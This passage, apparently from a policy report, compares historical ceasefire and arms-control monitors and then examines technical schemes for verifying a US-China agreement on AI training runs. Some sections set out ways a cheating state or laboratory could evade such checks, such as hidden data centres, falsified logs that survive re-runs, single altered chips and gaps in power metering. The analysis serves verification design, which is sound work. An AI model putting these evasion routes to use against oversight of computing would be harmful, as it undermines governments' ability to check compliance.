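It is less clear how well inspections worked in the South. Time magazine wrote that the teams "freely ranged" there. Jonsson's sources describe prompt and probably fair reporting at first. They also describe careless records on the UN side and, from April 1954, restrictions much like those in the North. American officials accused the Polish and Czechoslovak teams of spying. According to United Nations minutes, a speaker complained that a South Korean general had warned the two delegations in November 1954 to leave the country within a week.

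By the end of February 1954, the UN Command had reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft and the other side had reported none, according to the British figures. The UN Command suspended inspections in the South in 1956, blaming northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. In 1957 it also dropped the ban on new weapons to bring in more modern ones. Jonsson points out that the armistice did not allow one side to make such changes alone.

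The commission had failed as a verifier, yet both sides now wanted to keep it, and Jonsson thinks it still helped preserve the peace. Stars and Stripes (2007) reported that Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates held its 3,000th meeting in January 2007, although North Korea had not recognised the armistice since 1991.

### Indochina: a third vote

The Geneva Accords of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina, gave their supervisory commissions three members each, which avoided tied votes. Canada represented the Western camp, Poland the Soviet one and India the non-aligned countries, according to the University of Toronto Libraries. India chaired the commissions. According to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*, inspection teams had equal numbers from each country and were supposed to report unanimously, but a member who disagreed could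 submit a minority report.

On the commission for Vietnam, India sided once with Canada and once with Poland. In June 1962 India and Canada found that North Vietnam was sending arms and men into the South, and that South Vietnam's military ties with the United States also broke the accords. Poland dissented. *208. Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, records that India wrote a refutation of the dissent. In February 1965, after American aircraft bombed North Vietnam, India signed a majority report with Poland, and Canada dissented, according to Hansard.

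Anyone who knew the members' sympathies could have predicted Poland's dissent in 1962 and Canada's in 1965. India's votes were more informative because they went against each camp in turn. India had its own interests, including showing that a non-aligned country could manage a dispute between the blocs, but those interests did not commit it in advance to blaming either North or South Vietnam.

A majority of the commission could publish a finding but could not make either government admit inspectors. By mid-1962 the commission had complained to both Saigon and Hanoi about their lack of cooperation, and its report said that South Vietnam had persistently denied it the right to inspect since the previous December. The commission reported to Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairmen of the Geneva conference. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had suggested the co-chairmen call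 on both Vietnams to cooperate again, but that Moscow had not taken up the suggestion (Hansard, 1962).

The members' ties to one camp had other uses. In 1964 and 1965 Blair Seaborn, the Canadian commissioner, carried American messages to Hanoi. North Vietnam could take him seriously as a messenger because he was close to Washington, though that closeness was also a reason to doubt his impartiality as a commissioner.

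### The United States in Sinai

In September 1975 Egypt and Israel agreed that Israel would withdraw from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes for an army crossing the Sinai desert. Neither trusted the other to stay out, so they accepted up to 200 American civilians, who started work in February 1976 as the Sinai Field Mission. The Americans watched the approaches with ground sensors and checked two surveillance stations, one Egyptian and one Israeli.

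The United States was not neutral. It armed Israel, was trying to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union, and had promised help to both. But it stood to lose if either used the agreement to prepare an attack, which gave it something like the exploitation aversion that Kydd looks for in a mediator.

The agreement also required the Americans to report any movement of armed forces into the passes immediately to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the area. The United States therefore could not withhold a report to protect a friend without breaking its own commitment. Neither Egypt nor Israel alone could send the mission home, but the United States had agreed to leave if both asked.

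The mission reported mostly minor violations, and both governments kept working with it. After their 1979 peace treaty, the mission took on further checks until 1982, when the Multinational Force and Observers replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, written soon after the 2003 Iraq war, describes this force as unique. It works outside the UN, reports directly to the two treaty parties, and must carry out an extra check within 48 hours if either asks. Eleven countries took part at the time, including Colombia and Fiji.

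American money and attention surely helped, but the job was also easy. Few people lived near the passes, tank columns are easy to identify, and both governments were moving towards peace. The case shows that a patron with obvious interests can be an acceptable monitor, but not that the patron made the peace last.

### Lebanon since November 2024

Monitors had much more to do under the November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon. A committee with an American chairman, which also included France, the two armies and the UN peacekeeping force UNIFIL, was to monitor it. Hezbollah and other armed groups were to stop attacking Israel, and Israel was to stop offensive operations in Lebanon. Under the text, these obligations did not remove either country's right to self-defence, according to a summary in Israel National News' *US seeks southern Lebanon ceasefire in exchange for greater pressure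 on Hezbollah*. The Lebanese government was to leave only its official forces armed, according to the Peace Agreements Database.

Israel kept bombing what it called Hezbollah's attempts to rearm and described the strikes as self-defence, but Lebanon called them violations of the ceasefire. Monitoring could not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the ceasefire allowed as well as about the facts. By the ceasefire's first anniversary, UNIFIL had counted roughly 10,000 Israeli violations, most of them flights through Lebanese airspace, while Israel complained that UNIFIL had let Hezbollah build up its forces despite the peacekeepers' presence.

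In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, Hezbollah attacked Israel and the fighting in Lebanon resumed. A ten-day truce from 16 April made talks possible (text in Jewish Virtual Library, *Ten Day Cessation of Hostilities to Enable Peace Negotiations*, 2026). On 26 June Israel and Lebanon signed a framework that links a gradual Israeli withdrawal to the disarmament of Hezbollah. Hezbollah is not a party to the framework, and one of its officials warned of civil war (OPB, *Israel and Lebanon sign framework agreement with US*, 2026). The framework again preserves each government's right to defend itself and sets up a military coordination group with American participation (Naharnet, *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement*).

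American troops in both countries were to monitor both armies. "We'll call balls and strikes, if you will," an American official said in Naharnet's *US military to have 'direct role' in monitoring actions* (2026), comparing the job to a baseball umpire's. An umpire announces each call to both teams, but the official said the troops would report violations to the Trump administration, whose political leaders could then put pressure on either side.

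The first trial began on 21 July, when Lebanese troops moved into the town of Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh as the Israelis left, according to Al-Monitor's *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026). Israel, Lebanon and the United States were still bargaining over who would verify that such places were free of weapons. In August, Israel and Lebanon reportedly agreed on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as candidates, and Washington was to choose among them. Arab News' *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament in Lebanon* adds that Israel wanted the inspections to include private homes, which the Lebanese army had resisted searching for fear of unrest. Israel's embassy in Washington said that negotiations were continuing and nothing was agreed, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *British troops ‘to help ensure Hezbollah has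 disarmed’*. Israel and the United States had reportedly kept France off the list (Naharnet's *Italy, UK, Switzerland, Indonesia may participate in pilot zones mechanism* (2026)).

A dispute over one site in Lebanon shows why a trusted record matters. On 20 October Israel accused the Lebanese army of letting Hezbollah keep using a facility at Kfarra and move weapons out of it. The army replied that its troops had first entered the site in December 2025 and stopped work in March because Israel threatened to bomb it and the monitoring committee asked for a pause. It said they returned in August and closed the site on 16 October. Yeni Şafak's *Lebanese army rejects Israeli claims over Hezbollah disarmament* reports the army's claim that the committee had documented all of this. If so, the committee could settle much of the argument by publishing its dated records.

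Neither side is happy with the American arrangements. On the day US-mediated military talks opened in Florida, a senior Lebanese official said Washington had "imposed" them, according to Ynet's *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament*. Ynet also cites an unnamed Lebanese source who claimed that Israel was not cooperating with the US-backed verification mechanism and wanted a direct operations room with the Lebanese army instead. The talks ended on 21 October while Israeli strikes continued (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel, Lebanon hold ‘working level’ talks in Florida*). Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, rejected outside forces altogether, saying "We trust only our own soldiers." Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* reports this alongside an Israeli claim to have found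 Hezbollah weapons within 250 metres of UN positions.

UNIFIL's mandate ends on 31 December 2026. Lebanon wants an international presence to stay, and the United States has been looking for a smaller substitute. LBCI's *US considers post-UNIFIL monitoring mechanism for Lebanon-Israel agreement* (2026) reported on 13 November that officials were considering a body like the one in Sinai, perhaps staffed by civilians. A week later, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that Washington was talking to several countries about "being that verifying force", without naming them (The National's *US in talks with several countries on force to verify Hezbollah disarmament* (2026)). The Sinai model would have to change considerably, because its observers watch a desert on behalf of two governments that both want the treaty. In Lebanon, observers would be looking for rockets in villages, against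 the wishes of an armed group that did not sign the agreement.

### Gaza since October 2025

The United States also set up the main monitoring centre for the Gaza ceasefire, which took effect on 10 October 2025. About 200 American troops went to the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, where they worked with Israeli officers and officials from other countries. No American troops were to enter Gaza. The centre monitored both Israel and Hamas, but Hamas had no seat there.

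The centre could observe some events directly. In late October an American drone filmed men taking an aid lorry in southern Gaza. US Central Command published the footage and called the men suspected Hamas operatives, which the authorities in Gaza denied. The video showed the theft, but the command inferred who the thieves were.

American political support for Israel made it harder for Hamas to see the centre as impartial. On 28 October, after an attack in Rafah killed an Israeli soldier, Israel launched strikes that killed more than 100 people, according to Gaza's health ministry. Hamas denied involvement in the Rafah attack. Donald Trump said Israel was right to hit back and that nothing would endanger the ceasefire. Hamas has repeatedly accused Washington of siding with Israel, while Israel accuses Hamas of keeping its weapons and attacking Israeli troops.

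Israel's relations with the Gaza support centre have been uneasy. In December 2025 The Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported that Israeli operatives had been recording meetings there and that an American general had told them to stop. The Israeli military said it was absurd to suggest that it gathered intelligence on its partners. In August 2026 Israel was considering expelling British officials from the centre, according to a Financial Times report carried by LBCI.

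A UN Security Council resolution of November 2025 gave wider duties to a Board of Peace under Trump and to an international stabilisation force, with a mandate to the end of 2027. The board's closeness to Trump makes it less acceptable elsewhere. Arab News's sources thought European governments might refuse to let it oversee the checks in Lebanon.

### Iraq: what governments did with the inspectors

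UN inspectors depend on governments for staff, aircraft and intelligence, although they do not work for a patron. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, borrowed most of its experts from member states. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. When Iraq hid documents and equipment, UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications, with help from the United States and others, to learn how Iraq was hiding them.

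It is well established that UNSCOM used eavesdropping for its own work and that governments received some of what it collected. A more serious claim is that the United States used the inspectors as cover. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed officials, that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without telling the UN. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and others had pressed inspectors to look for things outside their mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts. His successor, Richard Butler, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone.

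UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks and helped to expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. That record does not fit Iraq's broadest charge, that the inspections were only a pretext for espionage. But Iraq still had a reason to shut the inspectors out. The inspectors left in December 1998, and within hours American and British aircraft were attacking Iraq. The targets included units that protected the regime, which the inspectors had been studying because those units also hid weapons.

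UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, employed its inspectors as UN staff. According to the Arms Control Association, its head, Hans Blix, said he would throw out any inspector he found working for "other agencies".

When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they came under pressure from the United States, which wanted them to find more. Vice President Dick Cheney had called such inspections "at best useless". In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. The Arms Control Association writes that they were probably water trucks and that inspectors had already seen them up close. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the council that documents purporting to show Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

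Washington had promised to give UNMOVIC evidence against Iraq. Ifft writes that it failed to do so, either because it shared only part of what it had or because it had nothing to share. Blix later said that the tips his inspectors followed had led them to something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. Ifft suggests that inspectors can use a tally like this to learn whose tips to follow.

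In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq still had not genuinely accepted disarmament, but he also insisted that weapons unaccounted for did not necessarily exist. After the invasion, American-led investigators with more time, money and access reached essentially the same conclusion as the UN teams. The UN findings were sound, but the inspectors lost their influence on the decision to invade because Washington did not believe them.

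### Iran's charges against the IAEA

The IAEA's work in Iran shows how an international body can use an interested state's information without simply accepting its case. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel, which wanted the agency to find violations, gave the IAEA copies. The inspectors then took their own samples and found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. These findings were evidence even for someone who distrusted the archive.

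Iran accuses the IAEA of serving its enemies. In June 2025 Iranian officials said they had documents proving that the agency had passed confidential Iranian correspondence to Israel. Nobody independent has confirmed this. Iran also says that the agency prepared the way for war. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked the next day. This timing does not establish that the agency intended to prepare the way for an attack. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejected the charge, and said days after the attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

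After American aircraft joined the attack, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the last inspectors left in early July. Some returned to the Bushehr power reactor in August. By November 2025 they had visited about a dozen undamaged facilities but none of the bombed enrichment sites. The IAEA could no longer account for Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. When its board demanded fuller access that month, Iran cancelled a September agreement on how to resume inspections.

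In 2023, before the war, Iran also barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. Its safeguards agreement allowed each refusal, but together the refusals reduced the agency's ability to notice small discrepancies.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in early 2026. In October, Hürriyet Daily News relayed a New York Times report that both militaries had plans for further strikes. An inspector who located the missing uranium would reassure the world, but might also give the two militaries a target. Iran may have weapons work to hide, may fear being bombed, or both, and its refusals look the same in each case. This is the most severe form of Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. It applies even if inspectors leak nothing, because the agency reports to a board on which Iran's opponents sit.

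### Leverage and silence

Leverage helped the American monitors in Sinai. Egypt and Israel both wanted things from Washington, and either risked not getting them if it was reported for a violation. The Swedish officers who carried out inspections at Sinuiju, in North Korea, had nothing to offer or withhold.

A patron's own interests also give it reasons to keep quiet. A public accusation commits the patron to act, possibly against an ally in the week before an election, and a private call may get better results. These reasons make the American procedure in Lebanon defensible, but an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether the United States settled a violation quietly, judged it harmless or ignored it as a favor to an ally.

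The cases of Lebanon and Gaza give reason to suspect selective reporting but do not prove it. One drone video of an aid theft is weak evidence. A proper test would compare everything the monitors recorded with everything they released, but most of the record is secret.

An honest monitor can look biased if it can detect one side's violations more easily than the other's, so counting violations by side would not show whether it is biased. Suppose two parties each commit 100 violations, one by flying aircraft across a border and the other by hiding rockets in houses. A monitor that sees 90% of the flights and 10% of the rockets will report 90 violations by one side and 10 by the other. UNIFIL had a similar problem because it could track aircraft easily but had little power to search private property. Israel's complaint that UNIFIL missed Hezbollah's weapons and Lebanon's complaint about Israeli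 flights could both be correct.

The Sinai rules made it harder for the American monitors to withhold findings selectively. They had to determine only whether armed forces were entering the passes, and they had to report the answer to all parties at the same time. In Lebanon, monitoring also involves judging what counts as self-defence, and the findings go to Washington first.

For the declared-run agreement, no outside state has the leverage over both the United States and China that Washington had over Egypt and Israel. A country that hosts data centres or makes parts for chips has something both want, but either government could punish it severely. Such a monitor would be more like India in Vietnam, able to embarrass a violator but not compel it. It would need to be free to publish its own report when the other monitors disagreed. It would also do best with a question about as plain as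 the one in Sinai, such as whether a declared building used more power last month than the declared run could have required.

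## Devices and protocols that distrustful states could share

Two governments could use an electricity meter to settle a simple question without relying on a monitor's word, but both would have to trust the meter. Nuclear scientists have faced a harder version of this problem. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads, but according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, negotiators have not addressed verifying the warheads themselves, partly because doing so might expose classified information.

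### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a warhead, and an inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could help, but its readings might also reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a closed unit that processes the detector's readings and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

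Both sides have reason to suspect the unit. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Once the unit has measured a warhead, the host doesn't want it to leave the building, but the inspector wants to take it home and examine it.

Random selection can help an inspector detect rigged equipment supplied by the host. If the host brings ten identical units, the inspector can choose one to use and take the other nine apart. Assuming she can recognise a rigged unit, if the host rigs only one, there is a 90% chance that she finds it and a 10% chance that she uses it. If the host rigs all ten, she is certain to find out.

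Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together, so that neither had to accept a unit the other had built alone. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the inspection methods had to keep design information from the Norwegians.

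According to the UK government, the British and Norwegian teams negotiated what inspectors could do and visited the facilities in December 2008. In June 2009 they practised inspecting the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The UK-Norway Initiative (2016) later claimed that the work had made concrete progress without transferring any information that could help spread nuclear weapons.

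Even allies can lose confidence in such a process. American and British staff held a dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence could be disrupted. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) concluded from the two countries' joint work that effective monitoring must balance protecting information against providing enough of it.

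### A test that avoids recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), they proposed a test that avoids measuring secret information. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

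The test compares a warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into an array of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles that people can count without electronics. Fewer neutrons get through some parts of the warhead than others, so an ordinary image would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each array with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce.

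Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,800 neutrons normally reach one detector. The host preloads it with 3,200 counts to bring the total to 5,000, and adjusts every other detector to reach the same total. The inspector sees about 5,000 counts everywhere, whatever the warhead's design. If the host has removed material from the warhead so that 2,300 neutrons get through, that detector shows 5,500. Random variation at this level is typically about 71 counts, so an excess of 500 stands out.

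A dishonest host might load an array with a special negative made to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, once the host has loaded the arrays, the inspector randomly assigns them to the objects. In each round, the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of being paired with its special negative, so the host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected for five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

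An honest host reveals nothing about the design, but one that cheats or makes a mistake might, because the excess shows where the objects differ. The test also cannot show that the reference warhead is genuine. An inspector might take the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on.

The first results came from computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and his colleagues later ran a physical test, and Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them. They used metal cubes instead of warheads, so the test supports the physics but does not show how the method would work in a weapons plant with a hostile host.

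### Checking a training run in a second data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a scheme for AI that also makes the inspected party fix its evidence before anyone tests it. They assume difficult conditions, including that states can train models across many small data centres and that armed forces use AI for secret work. With China as the inspected party and the United States as the verifier, the scheme would work like this under the declared-run agreement:

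1. Both governments inspect the building, machines and cables of a Chinese data centre, and of a second data centre in a neutral country. They then watch both sites with cameras and sensors that would reveal tampering but not what the chips are computing. This makes the equipment mutually verified hardware.
2. They set up a "digital perimeter" around each site so that no data can cross it unnoticed. They can cut all outside connections, or install equipment that records or encrypts everything passing through.
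3. While the Chinese laboratory trains its model, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and results. The United States receives the commitments, and China keeps the data.
4. China later sends encrypted data from the run to the neutral data centre. Computers there calculate the commitments again. If these match the earlier ones, China has supplied the original data.
5. American test software checks the data against the agreement's rules. Both governments receive the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

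A program called a hash function produces the commitments by turning a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. China therefore could not replace an embarrassing log with a clean one after learning what the Americans wanted to check.

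The verifier also has reason to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a laboratory that knew the questions could train a model to pass. But a hostile verifier could abuse this secrecy. The United States, for example, could write a test that any Chinese model would fail, and China would have no way to see why.

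Harack and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of checking that private tests do what their owners claim. The United States and China could, for example, first run the American test on a model that both already accept as compliant. If that model failed, China would have good grounds to reject the test.

In one version of the scheme, the finished model leaves the data centre under two layers of encryption, and each government holds one key. China cannot use its model until the United States releases its key. Harack and colleagues expect this to encourage the inspected party to resolve doubts quickly. But the verifier is a rival that gains from every month of delay, so it would have a reason to keep finding new doubts. An agreement using this version would need a deadline after which another holder of the key could release it.

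If software cannot settle a question, a human assessor could examine the data inside the neutral data centre and send out only a yes or no. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for several years afterwards, or even housing them in isolation for years. They think isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

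The scheme can also verify only rules that software can check, and a model that uses the internet while it works can move data in and out in ways that are hard to follow. The neutral data centre would hold both governments' secrets, whoever runs it, and Harack and colleagues know of no publicly available solution to some of its security problems. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

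### Three devices from three suppliers

The third step in this scheme depends on the equipment that makes the commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest that if the two governments cannot agree on one trustworthy device, they might install several untrusted ones. The inspected party, the verifier and a credible third party would each supply a device that calculates commitments from the same network traffic, and any mismatch would alert everyone.

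With only two devices, a mismatch would show that one was wrong but not which. A hostile verifier could make its own device misreport and then accuse the inspected party of tampering. A third device would make this riskier, because two devices would disagree with the false one. The third supplier has to be independent, and China would probably not accept a device from a close American ally.

The American device would have to read Chinese data to calculate a commitment, but China could keep it from leaking that data. The traffic determines the correct commitment, so China could calculate it too and release the device's message only if the two matched. A matching message could not hide stolen data. China could also send the messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carried no information.

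*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about inspection results. If the inspected party knows some of what the verifier should learn, it can check outgoing messages for anything else. This reduces the verifier's freedom much as the fixed rule does in Salamanca's model of mediation. Even if a rival badly wants to steal secrets or invent a violation, its device can send only one acceptable message.

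### How many steps to re-run

Commitments show that China has not changed its records since committing to them, but the records could have been false from the start. To check this, the verifier can have the neutral data centre repeat some of the logged training steps and compare the results with the records.

If 1% of the steps in a log are false, a randomly chosen step is true with probability 0.99, and 300 such steps are all true with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. Re-running 300 random steps therefore has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false step. That chance is nearly the same whether the log has 100,000 steps or ten million. In a run of a million equal-sized steps, 300 steps are only 0.03% of the work.

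The number needed rises quickly if false steps are rarer or harder to recognise:

| Share of steps that are false | Chance that re-running a false step exposes it | Steps to re-run for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

This arithmetic holds only if the inspected party commits to the whole log before the verifier chooses the steps, and cannot predict or influence the choice. Re-running a false step must also expose it. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating laboratory might be able to produce records that pass a re-run without having done the original computation. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but the problem remains unsolved.

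Honest steps must also give the same result when the verifier repeats them. This is not guaranteed, because large groups of chips may perform the same additions in a different order, which slightly changes the answer. If 0.1% of honest steps fail to match for this reason, re-running 300 of them produces at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. A wider tolerance for differences would reduce false alarms but make cheating easier. As with the setup for testing AI models, the two sides should agree on the tolerance before either has a result to defend. They should also respond to a single mismatch by re-running more steps, because one mismatch is weak evidence of cheating.

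Random checks are useful against cheating that affects many steps. If a laboratory needs to falsify only one of a million steps, re-running 300 gives the verifier a 0.03% chance of finding it. Re-running logged steps also cannot reveal a second training run that the laboratory left out of the log.

The verifier could look for an undeclared run by comparing the work recorded in the log with the work the chips could have done, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and power meters can estimate their total work to within 5%. Over a year, the error could reach 4.4 million chip-hours, as much as 2,000 chips could do in three months. An undeclared run of that size could go unnoticed. More precise sensors would help but might also reveal more about the laboratory's methods.

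### Six layers and the trust each requires

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could, if it worked well, check compliance without the others. The layers require different kinds of trust, as this summary shows:

| Layer | What it does | What the verifier must trust | What the inspected party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its protection against tampering | That the features give nobody else access or control |
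| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | That the taps cover enough traffic and nobody has altered them | That the taps contain no tools for spying or sabotage |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters track power or heat, and separate computers re-run declared work | The meters, the estimates and the tests for faked records | That readings and re-runs leak no secrets |
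| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | That enough employees know the truth and dare to report it | That they report only on compliance |
| Interviews | The verifier questions employees | That employees cannot all lie convincingly | That questions stay within the agreed limits |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Its own agencies | Nothing, since it does not consent |

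Baker and colleagues think the three personnel-based layers could be ready soonest because they need little new technology. They counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A training run would be hard to keep secret with a workforce of that size, but a government could use a small team of loyal employees. Such a team would be easier to assemble if AI systems took over more of the research.

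A stake in the result is most useful in the intelligence layer of verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. Such a country would still have to decide whether to believe an accuser that won't show its evidence.

Several verification layers can compensate for each other's weaknesses if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each detect a violation 60% of the time would together detect about 94% of violations if their failures were independent, but only 60% if the same trick defeated all three. Network taps and power sensors from the same factory could share a hidden fault, so adding a whistleblower programme might help more than a third device.

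A cheating state will also look for the weakest part of the system. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: whether declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. If the system detects 90% of the violations covered by the first three checks but only 20% of hidden data centres, a rational cheater will build a hidden data centre.

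### The chip supplier as an interested party

Companies that make AI chips also have a stake in verification. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

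Everyone in this dispute had an interest in the answer. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. Washington had reasons to want chips that reliably reported their location, which would help an American verifier find smuggled hardware. The same feature worried Beijing, which might expect it to help the United States select targets or disable chips in a crisis.

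If a Chinese data centre replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, China would worry less about backdoors, but the United States would doubt the records those chips produced because it would have to rely on its rival's supplier. China would doubt the records from Nvidia chips in an American data centre for the same reason.

Inspection cannot settle these doubts for the most advanced chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody has a way to examine the tens of billions of transistors in such a chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could destroy and examine a random sample, which helps if a cheat must alter many chips. If 5% of the chips have been altered, examining 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the examiners recognise the change. Sampling is nearly useless if the cheat needs only one altered chip.

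Suppliers can weaken security without siding with either government. Baker and colleagues note that extra protection can slow a chip down or delay its release, which customers dislike. They cite an Intel report that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Faults in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

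These problems are the main argument for putting verification in separate devices. A network tap needs far less computing power than an AI chip, so engineers may be able to use older, simpler components that both sides can examine. The two governments could also build the devices together. Baker and colleagues nevertheless expect serious difficulties, because the most informative taps would require changes to proprietary equipment around the chips, and precise monitoring might take millions of devices.

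### What engineers have built and tested

Most tests of this technology so far have been between organisations that want to cooperate. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way for several parties to approve code and run it on their private data without revealing it to each other. They used confidential computing, a set of chip features that protects data even while the chip processes it. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but warns against assuming it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

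Two companies are working on systems closer to those in the proposals. They jointly describe their work in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which came after leading figures at AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support such tools. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a computer has erased its memory.

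The startup Lucid Computing is running a test bed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This gives Lucid, which benefits if governments decide that verification works, less opportunity to choose easy tests. The Chinese government would still want its own specialists to attack the equipment, since a team funded by a rival might keep the best attack to itself.

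Amodo describes both projects as under way and gives no results, so its account does not show that either system can detect cheating. A fair test would have to count both kinds of error and include attempts to steal data through the verification equipment, because a device that caught every undeclared run could still be unacceptable to the laboratory if it exposed the laboratory's data.

Earlier work on the components found weaknesses. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, although some products have improved. Harack and colleagues note that very detailed power readings can leak data from a chip even when the chip uses confidential computing. Averaged readings are safer but less informative, and even detailed ones cannot yet show reliably what kind of work a data centre is doing.

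A device that restricts what chips can do might be simpler than one that monitors them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data the chips would need to exchange to join a big training run efficiently.

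Inspectors could check such a link without seeing any code or customer data. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. The declared-run agreement could then exempt groups of chips with slow links from detailed logging. The speed limit would have to change as researchers found ways to train models with less communication between chips. It also would not suit laboratories that wanted to train models at night on the same chips that serve customers during the day.

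Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed still needed years of research, but ordinary inspections, in which people visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, could begin almost at once. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI and so has its own interest in showing that governments could verify them. MIRI's March 2026 update, *Summary*, nevertheless acknowledges that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker.

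### Hidden sites and badly chosen rules

Someone has to install each of these devices, so even a perfect network tap in a declared data centre reveals nothing about a building the inspectors don't know about. Satellite images may help find large sites, but a government can put a data centre underground or spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings.

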